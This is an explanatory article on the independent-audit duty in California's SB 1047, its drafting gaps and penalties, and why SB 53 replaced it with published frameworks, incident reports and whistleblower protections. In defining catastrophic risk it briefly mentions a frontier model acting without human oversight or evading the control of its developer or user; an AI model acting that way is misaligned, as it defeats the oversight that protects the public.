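# Independent audits in California's SB 1047 and their replacement by transparency in SB 53

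## The two California bills and what an audit is

SB 1047 and SB 53 are California bills on the safety of the largest artificial intelligence models, both written by state senator Scott Wiener. SB 1047, which the legislature passed in August 2024, would have required developers of these models to hire an outside auditor every year. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. SB 53, which he signed in September 2025, requires developers to publish an account of how they manage risk and to report certain incidents to the state, and it protects employees who warn of dangers. It does not require audits. For about seven weeks in the summer of 2025, the bill included an audit requirement due to start in 2030, but the legislature removed it before the final votes.

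Both bills respond to the worry that a very capable model could help someone kill many people, or could do great damage by itself, and both require the developer to write down how it will prevent this. SB 1047 would also have required an independent auditor to check the developer's compliance, whereas SB 53 relies on publication instead. What California lost and gained by the change, and why legislators made it, depends on what an auditor of an AI developer would have done and whether anyone was in a position to do it.

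### Frontier models and the threshold of 10^26

The bills concern foundation models, which are trained on a broad set of data, designed for general use and adaptable to many different tasks. Examples include the models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. The number of arithmetic operations this takes is a rough measure of the size of the effort. SB 53 defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained using more than 10^26 operations.

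SB 1047 used the same number, 10^26 operations, and its definition of a computing cluster helps show how large that is. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) requires a cluster to have a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second. A cluster of exactly that size, running at full capacity, would take a million seconds, or between eleven and twelve days, to reach 10^26. Real training runs take longer because they achieve only part of the theoretical capacity.

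The threshold is a proxy, since no particular danger begins at 10^26. The findings in the 8 July 2025 draft of SB 53, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), give the reasons for the choice. The number captured the frontier of the time and "only highly resourced developers spending hundreds of millions of dollars", so smaller companies behind the frontier would escape the bill's requirements. Timing probably mattered too, because SB 1047's duties began before training, when a developer can estimate the computing power but nobody can yet test what the model can do.

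Both bills as passed set thresholds in dollars as well as computing power. SB 1047 applied to "covered models", which had to cross the computing threshold and cost more than $100 million to train at market prices for cloud computing. Fine-tuning a covered model (training it further) created a new covered model if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. SB 53 uses the company's revenue instead of the cost of training. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, in *SB 53* (2025), anyone who has trained a frontier model, or has begun to, is a frontier developer. A frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year is a large frontier developer and has heavier duties.

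Three trade groups, the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet, objected to the revenue test in a letter that appears in the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), the Assembly's floor analysis of the final text. They argued that small companies can build risky models too, and gave the Chinese company DeepSeek as their example. They somewhat overstated how much the revenue test leaves out, because a frontier developer with revenue below $500 million must still report incidents and publish a shorter report on each model. But their underlying point also applies to the computing threshold. As acknowledged in the July findings, models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, might become dangerous later, and the legislature might then need another law.

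The two bills also define the harm they aim to prevent differently. SB 1047's "critical harm" covers mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It also covers harm on the same scale from a model that acts with little human supervision in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it, and other harm of comparable gravity. SB 53 uses the term "catastrophic risk" for a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must involve the model giving expert-level help with one of the same four kinds of weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or one of several crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control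 of its developer or user. Neither bill covers bias, copyright or other common complaints about AI.

### The people and the state offices

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom convened the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. The group published its final report on 17 June 2025. *What They Are Saying*, a press release from the office of Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat who represents San Francisco, describes the report's approach as "trust, but verify" and notes that the report endorses no specific legislation. Wiener presented SB 53 as a way to carry out the report's recommendations. The slogan doesn't specify who should do the verifying, so supporters of audits and supporters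 of disclosure could both adopt it.

Both bills let California's Attorney General sue. SB 1047 would also have made that office the main reader of the developers' documents. Developers would have sent it a signed statement of compliance each year and reports of safety incidents, and it could have asked for unredacted copies of their safety plans and the auditors' reports.

SB 53 divides oversight between the Attorney General and the Office of Emergency Services. The Attorney General can seek civil penalties and receives reports from whistleblowers. The Office of Emergency Services, which already houses the state's cybersecurity centre, receives incident reports and confidential summaries of the risks that large frontier developers find in their own internal use of their models. This division came late, as incident reports still went to the Attorney General in the text of 2 September 2025,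 according to the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), an earlier floor analysis. SB 53 does not give either office the routine job of checking a developer's records to see whether its published account is true.

### Auditing, retesting and publishing

Suppose a developer has a safety and security protocol, the written plan for managing risk that SB 1047 required. In it, the developer promises to ask every new model 200 questions about dangerous pathogens before release. Two biologists will grade the answers, and the developer will not release any model that gives useful help more than ten times.

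**Auditing the procedure.** An auditor checks the records to see whether the developer put all 200 questions to the model, whether two biologists graded the answers, and whether they finished before the release. She may find that one of the biologists was on leave and that a manager signed the form anyway. She needs documents and interviews for this, but she doesn't need to test the model herself.

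In an audit that reruns the test, an outside laboratory gets access to the model, asks it the same 200 questions and has its own biologists grade the answers. If the developer counted six useful answers and the laboratory counts fourteen, the developer may have followed every step of its plan and still released a model that the plan was meant to stop.

Under a transparency requirement, the developer publishes its own account of its testing. It might write on its website that it tested whether the model would help someone work with pathogens, that the result fell below the limit it had set, and that it therefore released the model. The public learns what the company promised and what it claims to have found, but nobody outside the company has seen how the answers were graded or run the test questions.

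SB 1047 called for a procedural audit, an annual "independent audit of compliance" with the bill's safety requirements. To make the protocols auditable, it required developers to state each protocol's requirements objectively and in enough detail for the developer or a third party to "readily ascertain" whether the developer had followed them. Without such a rule, a developer could simply promise "appropriate testing", and an auditor would have almost nothing specific to check.

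SB 1047 would have required developers to record their tests and results in "sufficient detail for third parties to replicate the testing procedure" and to keep the record for as long as the model was on offer plus five years. But the audit provision did not require the auditor to repeat any test, so an auditor could have confirmed only that the record was complete enough for a rerun. The July 2025 drafts of SB 53 had a weaker requirement that developers describe how far external entities could reproduce their risk assessments. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection did not include that item in its list of the contents required by the 5 September text.

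A compliance audit is useful in its own right because it can cover matters that no test of the model will show, such as whether the company protects its weights against theft, whether it could shut the model down, and whether the manager responsible for safety has real authority. Rerunning a test checks whether the original result was right, which a procedural audit can miss. Auditing requires skills like those of accountants and compliance lawyers, with technical help, while rerunning a test for biological or cyber risk requires specialists in those fields and close access to the model.

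SB 53 relies on publication. A large frontier developer must publish a frontier AI framework, the new name for its plan for managing catastrophic risk, and a transparency report with each new or substantially modified frontier model. According to the committee's analysis, the bill sets no particular standard for these documents. Developers must explain whether and how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The transparency report must state the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and a developer may truthfully report that none did.

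SB 53 requires a developer to publish a framework and comply with it, and prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Each violation can bring a civil penalty of up to $1 million. But unlike SB 1047, SB 53 does not require an independent auditor to check the developer's compliance every year, whether or not there has been an accident or a complaint.

The value of an outside check depends on how independent the assessor is. A third-party assessor is neither the developer nor part of it, but this definition leaves largely open who chooses the assessor, who pays, and who decides what the public may read. Under SB 1047, and under the audit clause that SB 53 briefly contained, the developer would have retained the auditor.

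### Dates and votes

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 28–29 August 2024 | The Assembly and then the Senate pass SB 1047 |
| September 2024 | Newsom vetoes SB 1047 and convenes the Working Group |
| 7 January 2025 | Wiener introduces SB 53 |
| 17 June 2025 | The Working Group publishes its final report |
| 8 July 2025 | Amendments add safety protocols, transparency reports and incident reports to SB 53 |
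| 17 July 2025 | Amendments add an audit duty that would start in 2030 |
| 2 September 2025 | Amendments remove the audit duty |
| 5 September 2025 | Amendments introduce the term "frontier AI framework" and send incident reports to the Office of Emergency Services |
| 12–13 September 2025 | The Assembly passes SB 53 by 59–7 and the Senate agrees by 29–8 |
| 29 September 2025 | Newsom signs SB 53 |
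| 1 January 2026 | SB 53 takes effect |

The audit duty appears to have been removed on 2 September. In the drafts that CalMatters reproduces, the audit section is struck out in the same version that raises the revenue test from $100 million to $500 million, and the floor analysis of the 2 September text already gives the higher figure and mentions no audit. The legislature's later analyses list the removal with the changes of 5 September, so it is easily misdated to that day.

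The vote counts come from *CA SB53* (2025), a record by the legislation-tracking service LegiScan. The Senate Rules Committee gives a different Assembly count, 45–7, in *SB 53* (2025), but adds that the roll call was not yet available, so this was presumably an interim count.

LegiScan also records that the Senate voted 37–0 for SB 53 on 28 May 2025, but that vote is weak evidence of support for the current law, because the bill then covered only whistleblowers and CalCompute, a plan for a public computing cluster. Senators first voted on the transparency duties in September, when they could only accept or reject the Assembly's amendments as a whole. The audit clause had been removed by then, so the full Senate never voted on a version of SB 53 that contained it.

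## How SB 1047's annual audit would have worked

The audit clause in SB 1047 passed both houses, unlike the one in SB 53. It is section 22603(e) of the bill's final text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), and is just over a page long. It covers who hires the auditor, what the report contains and who may read it, and leaves much of the rest to regulations that a state agency would have written later.

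### From hiring to publication

The audits would have begun on 1 January 2026. The bill gave the state no part in appointing the auditor, so the developer would have chosen one and presumably paid the fee, as companies do with financial auditors. The audit had to be "independent", but the bill did not define independence. It did not stop a developer from hiring a firm that also sold it consulting work, or from keeping the same auditor for ten years, and it did not require auditors to have a licence or particular training.

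Developers could black out parts of the public version of their protocols to protect public safety, trade secrets or confidential information, but the auditor would have had access to "unredacted materials" as far as the audit required. "Materials" most naturally means documents and records, however, and the bill does not mention interviews with staff or use of the model itself. An auditor could have argued that she needed both, but if the developer disagreed, the bill gave her no regulator to appeal to. The section also did not apply where it would strictly conflict with the terms of a federal contract, so a secrecy clause in a defence contract might have kept the auditor away from the product covered by that contract.

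The auditor's report would have assessed in detail the steps the developer took to comply, listed any violations she found and included any recommendations. It would also have assessed the company's internal controls, including whether it had made senior staff responsible for compliance and given them enough power to do the job. The lead auditor would then have had to sign the report and certify the results. In the case of the developer whose manager signed the grading form for an absent biologist, the auditor would have recorded a failure to follow the protocol and perhaps recommended that the company block a release until both graders have signed. When assessing internal controls, she would have asked why the senior officer in charge hadn't noticed.

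The developer, not the auditor, would have published the report. It would have had to post a redacted copy conspicuously and send that copy to the Attorney General, who could then ask for the full one. The developer would have made the redactions itself, on the same grounds the bill permitted for the protocol. Members of the public could not have used California's Public Records Act to get the Attorney General's copy. The bill set no deadline for publishing the report, although it gave developers only 30 days to publish a materially changed protocol.

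SB 1047 would not have required an auditor who found something alarming during an audit to tell the state. An auditor who chose to report it might have had some protection, because the bill's whistleblower section counted contractors who help assess the risk of critical harm as "employees." It is debatable whether an outside audit firm fits that description.

The audit would have had no pass mark, so a developer could have kept selling its model after a highly critical report. It also would not have had to accept the auditor's recommendations. The report would have mattered mainly as evidence. Each violation it listed would have been a breach of state law, attested to by an auditor the developer had hired, and the Attorney General could have based a lawsuit on it.

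### What counted as compliance

The audit would have covered only the requirements of section 22603. The bill's whistleblower protections and the customer checks it required of computing cluster operators were in other sections, so the audit excluded them. Section 22603 still contained many duties, some much easier to check than others.

An auditor could check many of the bill's requirements from dates and records. She could see whether the developer had published its protocol, put a senior person in charge of it and reviewed it within the past year. Checking whether the developer had reported each safety incident within 72 hours would be harder, because she would need to know when staff first learned of it, but she could usually find that in emails and logs.

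Most of the detailed work would have concerned the protocol. SB 1047 would have required developers to implement their protocols as written, making their own promises legal duties. Since those promises had to be specific enough to check, an auditor could have checked the protocol line by line, for example by counting the 200 pathogen questions.

Because the developer would have written the promises, a company that promised only 20 questions would have passed the same check by asking 20. To prevent this, the bill required the protocol to specify protections that, if they worked, would meet the developer's duty to take "reasonable care" to avoid producing a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The auditor would therefore have had to judge whether 20 questions were enough, as well as whether the company had asked them.

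The section requires "reasonable care" five times: in the protocol, the design of the tests, any other precautions, the safeguards before release, and efforts to make a model's actions traceable to that model. The cybersecurity duty is similarly open-ended. Protections had to be reasonable and appropriate to the risks, including attacks by "advanced persistent threats", the bill's term for expert and well-funded intruders.

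Reasonable care is a standard from negligence law, and it means roughly the care a sensible person would take in the circumstances. A jury usually applies it after an accident, when it knows what went wrong and has heard experts from both sides. An auditor would have had to apply it alone and in advance, to a technology with little history of accidents.

The bill did list four considerations for deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care, and called them relevant but not conclusive:

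- the quality of the protocol
- how faithfully the developer followed it
- whether it was better or worse than the protocols of developers with comparably powerful models
- how rigorously the developer investigated and managed the risks

These factors appear to have been written for courts. The bill's 16 April 2024 version included a very similar list to guide a new state office in drafting model jury instructions. The factors are harder for an auditor to use. For example, an auditor comparing protocols could have read other companies' plans only in redacted form, and there were few companies to compare. If all of them tested too little, a developer that did the same would have looked normal.

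Two competent auditors could therefore have reached opposite conclusions about the same company. In the pathogen test, for example, one auditor might have accepted the limit of ten useful answers because other developers had similar limits, while another might have thought that even one useful answer about a dangerous pathogen was too many. Searching the company's records further would not have settled the disagreement. Auditors who wanted to avoid such disputes would probably have concentrated on whether the developer had considered the limit and documented its reasons. They could have checked this, but it would have been weak evidence that the limit was safe.

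The hardest duty to audit was the ban in section 22603(c) on using or releasing a covered model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Because the audit covered the whole section, a literal reading would have required the auditor to decide whether the model was too dangerous to release. That reading fits poorly with the required contents of the audit report, which mostly concern the developer's "steps to comply" and its internal controls. Auditors would most likely have preferred a narrower reading, under which they would assess how the developer reached its decision but not whether the decision was right.

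By 1 January 2027, California's Government Operations Agency would have had to publish guidance on preventing unreasonable risks, which could have given auditors something more specific than "reasonable care" to measure against. But developers would only have had to consider the guidance, along with industry best practice and federal advice, so an auditor could not have treated a departure from it as a violation in itself.

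### Test records and the missing rerun

Before releasing a model, a developer would have had to assess whether it was reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a critical harm, and to record the tests in enough detail for them to be replicated. For the pathogen questions, that would have meant keeping the questions, the exact version of the model, its settings, the instructions to the graders and the grades they gave. If the developer had kept only the final score of six useful answers, an auditor could have reported a violation without running any tests.

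The bill required developers to make the record only "as and when reasonably possible". The phrase may have been meant for tests that are hard to record in full, such as a long improvised conversation with the model, but a developer could also have used it to excuse sparse records.

Earlier versions of the bill, including the April text and the California Legislature's text of 3 July 2024, required the protocol to describe the testing procedure in enough detail for others to replicate it. Developers had to write the protocol before training began, so an auditor would have learned from it what the company planned to do. The final bill instead applied the requirement to the tests the company used in its assessment. This was better for auditors, who need to know what the staff did.

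The bill did not expressly require the auditor to rerun any test, or promise the auditor the access, computing power or specialist graders needed to do so. One could argue that the duty was implied, because replicable records would otherwise seem pointless, but investigators could also have used the records after an accident. The Government Operations Agency might have added a duty to rerun tests through its regulations, which had to ensure the "effectiveness" of audits.

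Without such a rule, the auditor's review would have been the main outside check on the test records. Developers would have had to publish their protocols and audit reports but not their test records, and the Attorney General could have requested unredacted copies of only those two documents. A prosecutor could presumably have obtained the records in a lawsuit, but otherwise only the auditor would have had a clear right to see them.

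### The officer's signed statement

SB 1047 would also have required the developer's chief technology officer, or someone more senior, to sign an annual statement of compliance submitted to the Attorney General. The first statement would have been due within 30 days of the model's release, or of its first use for anything beyond training and evaluation. The developer would have had to keep submitting statements for as long as the model, or the developer's own derivatives of it, stayed in commercial or public use.

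The officer would have had to describe the critical harms that the model might reasonably cause and the result of the pre-release assessment. She would also have had to explain how she had checked compliance, including which documents she reviewed, what testing supported the statement and how to contact any third parties she relied on. The Attorney General's staff could then have asked those third parties what they had checked.

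The statement would have had to go further than the audit report in one respect. The officer, an employee of the company being audited, would have had to assess the risk that the protocol might fail to prevent a critical harm even if everyone followed it. No item in the auditor's report covered that risk as directly, although an auditor who took "reasonable care" seriously would have had to consider it.

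A developer's compliance statement would often have been due long before its audit was finished. A developer that released a model in March 2026 would have had to submit the statement by April. But it could have waited until December to retain an auditor, since the bill only required it to do so at some point each year, and the audit report might not have appeared until well into 2027. The Attorney General could therefore have had only the company's own statement to rely on for most of the model's first year on the market.

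It is uncertain how much assurance the officer's signed statement of compliance would have provided. The April and July versions of the bill required the officer to sign under penalty of perjury, but the final version did not. The signature would still have put some pressure on companies to hire an auditor, because the section required them to hire one, and an officer at a company that hadn't could not truthfully have stated that it complied.

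### Audits a year ahead of their rules

SB 1047 would have required the Government Operations Agency to issue binding audit rules by 1 January 2027, a year after the audits were due to begin, and every year after that. The rules would have had to ensure the integrity, independence, efficiency and effectiveness of the audits and be consistent with guidance from the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute and the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

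The agency could hardly have finished the rules early, because a new Board of Frontier Models had to approve them before they took effect. The bill provided for the board's nine members only from 1 January 2026, the day the audits were to begin. Five seats were for a member of the open-source community, a member of the AI industry, and experts in weapons, AI safety and cybersecurity. Two were for academics who specialise in AI. The Senate Rules Committee could choose anyone for the other two, and no seat was reserved for someone who knew about auditing.

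In the meantime, auditors would have had to follow "best practices for auditors", but the bill did not say whose. Financial auditors can look up how many transactions to sample and what to do when a client withholds a document. In 2026, auditors of AI developers would have had to work out much of this themselves or negotiate it with the client. Two developers could have published similar-looking reports even if one auditor had spent three months reviewing files and the other a week.

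Starting audits before the agency wrote binding rules would have given it a few real reports to learn from and given developers an early reason to put their records in order. But habits formed in the first year might have lasted. The agency would have had to consult industry and consider standards from self-regulatory bodies, so it could have written rules that favored an approach suited to the first auditors and their clients.

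The bill also cites the wrong subdivision for its audit rules. Section 22603(e)(2) requires auditors to follow regulations issued under subdivision (d) of section 11547.6 of the Government Code, but that subdivision is about updating the computing thresholds for covered models, and the audit rules are in subdivision (e). AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), a separate copy of the bill in a collection of AI policy documents, contains the same reference, so this is unlikely to be a copying error.

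The mistaken cross-reference would probably have done little harm. Subdivision (e) applies its rules to audits under section 22603(e), and courts were to interpret the bill liberally to achieve its purposes. An auditor who argued that she had to follow only the rules on computing thresholds would have been unlikely to succeed.

### Penalties for developers and auditors

The penalties were a more serious weakness, because SB 1047 set no fine for a developer that skipped its audit if skipping it caused no harm and posed no imminent danger.

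The main fine for developers applied to violations that caused death, bodily injury, property damage or theft, or amounted to an imminent risk or threat to public safety. It could reach 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones, or $10 million and $30 million if that computing power cost $100 million. A missed audit is a failure of oversight, so it would be hard to prove that it caused an injury. If an unaudited model posed an imminent threat, the Attorney General could more easily have sued over its release than over the missing report.

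The bill's other fines did not cover the gap, because one applied to certain violations of the whistleblower section and another applied to auditors and to operators of computing clusters.

The Attorney General could still have sued. For any violation of the bill, a court could grant an injunction, award legal fees and order "any other relief" it thought appropriate. A judge could thus have ordered a developer that skipped its audit to hire an auditor, and a developer that defied the order would have been in contempt of court. The court would probably have hesitated to impose a fine as "other relief", because the bill lists its fines separately and with limits. A developer caught skipping an audit would therefore probably have had only to pay legal fees and get the audit it already owed.

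Bad publicity might have been a stronger deterrent. Anyone could have seen that a developer had published no report, and after an accident a plaintiff would have cited the missing audit as a sign of carelessness, although the bill's four considerations on reasonable care do not mention audits. A clean report would have been useful evidence in a developer's defence but would not have made it immune from liability.

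In the April 2024 version of the bill, a court could issue an injunction only in response to harm or an imminent risk, while the fine, up to 10 percent of the cost of developing the model, had no such condition. The final text made the fine, rather than the injunction, depend on harm. The April version was stronger for enforcing an audit duty, since audits are meant to find problems before anyone is hurt.

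One of the two drafting errors in the penalties for auditors is a wrong cross-reference. The bill singles out violations of paragraph (6) of the audit subdivision, but that paragraph requires the developer to publish the report, a duty an auditor cannot really violate. The ban on knowingly making a material misrepresentation is in paragraph (7). Someone probably inserted or moved a paragraph and forgot to update the reference.

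This error would have mattered less than it seems to, because the same clause would also have penalised an auditor who violated any other paragraph intentionally or with reckless disregard, and anyone who knowingly misrepresents a material fact meets that test. An auditor who carelessly missed what a competent one would have found would not have been fined under either reading.

The mistake about the amount is harder to resolve. The clause allows up to $50,000 for "a first violation of Section 22604", the section on computing clusters, so read literally it sets no amount for an auditor's first violation. It then allows up to $100,000 for any subsequent violation and up to $10 million in total for related ones. A court might have applied the $50,000 limit to auditors, reasoning that the legislature plainly meant to punish them too. But courts are often reluctant to impose a fine that a statute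 does not clearly authorise, and an auditor could reasonably have argued that it owed no fine for a first violation.

Even on the generous reading, a $50,000 penalty is small compared with the more than $100 million spent training the model. An audit firm would have had more to fear from losing its reputation or the client.

### How the clause changed during 2024

The final clause was the legislature's third attempt at requiring outside audits that year.

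| Text | Outside check | Start |
|---|---|---|
| 16 April 2024 | Audits, "including through third parties as appropriate" | No separate date |
| June 2024 committee amendments | Certificate from an accredited auditor before use or release | 1 January 2028 |
| 3 July 2024 | Annual compliance audit | 1 January 2028 |
| 22 August 2024 and final text | Annual compliance audit | 1 January 2026 |

The April version of the bill relied mainly on developers to report their own compliance. A senior officer would have certified compliance each year under penalty of perjury, and a proposed Frontier Model Division in the Department of Technology would have reviewed the certificates and run an optional scheme to accredit outside assessors. A developer could have exempted its model from most of the duties by determining, before training, that the model would have no hazardous capability.

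In its analysis for the 18 June hearing, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed abolishing the exemption and making outside audits mandatory. From 2028, a developer would have needed a certificate of compliance from an accredited auditor before using or releasing a covered model. According to CalMatters's transcript of the hearing, Wiener accepted these amendments.

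The committee described the new audit requirement in a few lines and gave no separate argument for it. But its analysis opens with a letter from current and former employees of AI companies, who warned that the companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight", and the amendments are consistent with that concern. The committee also recognized that whoever accredits the auditors helps decide how strictly the law applies, which was one reason it put the Frontier Model Division under a board with members appointed by the governor and both houses of the legislature.

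The strongest version of the duty would have barred developers from releasing a product without a certificate, so an auditor could have stopped a release by refusing to sign. But the auditor could have been mistaken or overcautious, and if the state had accredited only two or three firms by 2028, developers would have had to queue for them.

The certificate requirement stayed in the bill for about two weeks. According to the law firm Foley, the Assembly Judiciary Committee approved the bill on 2 July, and the next day's text replaced the certificate with an annual audit, still starting in 2028. The timing suggests that the change came from the committee's work, although the text does not explain it. The auditor no longer had to be accredited by the state, only to follow best practices. The same amendments removed a line from the June text that made audits, including by third parties, part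 of implementing the protocol. That line had no delayed start, so removing it left no duty to commission an audit before 2028.

The start date for audits moved from 2028 to 2026 in the second half of August. The legislature amended the bill on 19 August and again on 22 August, and the California Legislature's text of 22 August requires audits from 2026. Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024), a news report from 19 August, still gave 2028. This is weak evidence that the 22 August amendment changed the date, since the reporter may have been working from the July text.

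It is unclear why the legislature moved the start of the audits from 2028 to 2026. The official digest printed with the bill gives the new date without a reason. A late start made sense while the state had to set up an accreditation scheme first, but auditors no longer needed accreditation after July, and the August amendments abolished the Frontier Model Division, which would have run the scheme. The drafters may just have wanted a common date, since other parts of the final bill, including the new board, also took 1 January 2026 as their starting point. If so, they did not adjust the deadline for the audit rules to match. The rules were due by 1 January 2027, which was a year before the audits' original start date but a year after the new one.

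## The objections to SB 1047 and the veto

Audits were a minor issue in the campaign against SB 1047. Opponents wrote mostly about developers' liability for other people's misuse of their models, the future of open models (whose weights anyone can download and modify), and whether a state should regulate the subject at all. Two prominent letters criticised the audit requirement but did not propose removing it. Newsom's veto message does not mention audits.

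### The letters against the bill

The California Chamber of Commerce objected early, on behalf of a coalition of trade associations. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) quoted some of its objections in a June analysis. The chamber complained of vague requirements, harsh penalties and high compliance costs. It argued that liability should rest with the user who intended harm, and that developers could not publish open models if they had to be able to shut them down. The quoted passages do not mention audits, but the bill did not yet clearly require any when the chamber commented on it. The committee proposed mandatory audits in the same analysis.

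The chamber also complained that developers could not tell whether a model qualified for the bill's exemption before training it, because there was nothing yet to test. The committee agreed, but its remedy was to abolish the exemption, which was not what the chamber wanted. By then, nineteen organisations had registered opposition, including TechNet and the California Land Title Association.

By August the bill required annual audits starting in 2028. The most direct critic of this requirement was Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm with investments in nearly 100 AI companies. In a letter to Wiener on 2 August, the firm's chief legal officer listed the audit among several duties that would be expensive, especially for startups. He said that both auditors and companies would struggle without standard measures of AI safety. He also feared that competitors could use California's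 Public Records Act to obtain confidential material from the companies' reports.

The complaint about missing measures was the strongest of these, because an auditor would have had to judge whether a developer's precautions were good enough. The complaint about cost was weaker, because a new model came under the bill only if it cost more than $100 million to train, and an audit would probably have added little to that. Andreessen Horowitz replied that many startups raise such sums, and that anyone who modified a covered model would be subject to the law. But the committee's June definition of a developer covered only those who trained or fine-tuned a model with a very large amount of computing power, so a startup that made small changes to someone else's model would not have needed an auditor. The final bill addressed the worry about confidentiality with redactions and an exemption from public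 records requests.

Even this 14-page letter mentions the auditor in only a few sentences, under the heading on civil liability. None of its seven headed complaints is about audits.

Anthropic, the developer of Claude, wrote two letters that differ on this point. In the first, on 23 July, Anthropic (2024) offered to support the bill if the legislature made a long list of amendments. Removing the audit was not among them, so the company apparently accepted it. But one amendment would have left the audit requirement with little force, because it allowed the state to act before any harm occurred only if a developer failed to write, publish or follow its protocol, made false statements about it, or created an imminent risk of catastrophe. Skipping an audit alone would not have met any of these conditions.

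Anthropic also asked the legislature to lower its expectations for "independently reproducible" testing procedures. It explained that its own safety policy was less than a year old and that the first product launch under it had revealed many ambiguities. An auditor checking compliance with such a policy would have run into the same ambiguities. Reporting them might have helped the company improve the policy, but the auditor could not always have said whether the company had complied.

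In the second letter, sent to Newsom on 21 August after the main amendments, Anthropic (2024) named auditing as one of its remaining concerns. The company worried that the Government Operations Agency could use its binding rules for auditors, together with the bill's language about "reasonable care", to impose a particular view of safety before any harm had occurred. It did not expect this to happen, but thought the text was ambiguous enough to allow it. Auditors might neglect the most important safety questions if the state implemented the rules badly, but good implementation could produce clear standards and a working audit profession.

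Anthropic's objection was therefore to how the state might direct the auditors. In the same letter, the company listed third-party auditors among the ways to keep regulation adaptable. It also complained that the public and lawmakers had "no way to verify adherence" to companies' safety plans, and a compliance audit is meant to provide one. Anthropic proposed to remedy this through transparency, by whatever mechanism worked. It concluded that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", although it was not certain.

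Google and Meta also objected to the bill, and OpenAI (2024) opposed it outright in a letter to Wiener on the same day as Anthropic's second letter. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, argued that national security and competition with China called for federal rules, and that the bill might drive engineers and companies out of California. He did not mention audits, and his warning that states would compete with the federal government for scarce experts was about staff for public agencies.

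Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, thought the science was too immature for the bill. She wrote in a letter of 7 August that standards, benchmarks and evaluations were all badly underdeveloped (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She also objected to the shutdown duty and the likely effect on open models, and thought the bill neglected present harms such as discrimination and misinformation. She wrote that the bill required firms to follow guidance that did not yet exist, but it only required them to consider that guidance.

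Others could have extended Lofgren's argument about immature science to audits, though she did not. It would have been an objection to having auditors judge whether a developer's precautions were adequate, but not to having them check that the developer ran the tests it promised.

Eight Democratic members of California's delegation in Congress, including Lofgren, wrote to Newsom on 15 August. Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024) quotes their argument that developers could hardly certify certain outcomes without invading their users' privacy. This objection bears more directly on the audit, but SB 1047's auditor would have certified what the developer had done and would not have had to track what users did with the model.

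Four days later Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) told the Assembly's speaker that they still opposed the amended bill, but they praised its new public reporting requirements and its whistleblower protections. Both have close counterparts in SB 53.

| Letter (2024) | Objection to the audit | Main objections |
|---|---|---|
| California Chamber of Commerce, June, as quoted by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection | None | Liability for misuse by others, shutdown duty, vague rules |
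| Anthropic, 23 July | None | Penalties before harm, new state agency |
| Andreessen Horowitz, 2 August | Cost, missing standards, confidentiality | Liability, perjury, shutdown duty, open models |
| Lofgren, 7 August | None | Immature science, shutdown duty, open models |
| Lofgren and Eshoo, 19 August | None | Weak evidence, open models, federal role |
| Anthropic, 21 August | State control of auditors, vague "reasonable care" | Injunctions before harm |
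| OpenAI, 21 August | None | Federal role, national security, competitiveness |

No one listed in the table argued that there were too few auditors, but a year later that concern shaped the start date of SB 53's audit clause.

### Replies from supporters

Supporters also said little about the audit. The Assembly committee quoted arguments from two co-sponsors, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and Encode Justice, which wrote about the scale of the danger and the small number of models the bill would cover. The committee argued that the requirements were "not onerous" because they resembled national and international guidelines and procedures that developers already claimed to follow.

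The committee also denied that the bill created a state licensing regime. This denial was hard to reconcile with the auditor's certificate in the committee's own amendments, and it became more convincing only after the certificate was removed in July.

Wiener answered several critics individually. According to Andreessen Horowitz, he wrote to the firm on 1 July that the bill applied only to models costing over $100 million, that the firm's warnings of criminal liability for founders were misleading, and that the shutdown duty covered only models within a developer's control. The warnings had some basis, because the bill then required an officer to sign a statement under penalty of perjury, but perjury must be wilful, so an honest mistake would not qualify. The firm accepted this but still feared that officers would list every conceivable risk to protect themselves, which would make the statements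 less informative.

Wiener's reply to Lofgren, *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024), called some of her claims factually inaccurate and described innovation and public safety as complementary goals. He dismissed OpenAI's letter, saying it did not "criticise a single provision of the bill", as quoted in Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). He was nearly right. Kwon had named the safety protocols, the Attorney General's powers and the new board, but he objected that federal agencies should do this work and did not explain what was wrong with the requirements themselves.

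Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the most cited researchers in the field, endorsed the bill. Both had signed a 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic had also signed it, but the signatories disagreed about the bill.

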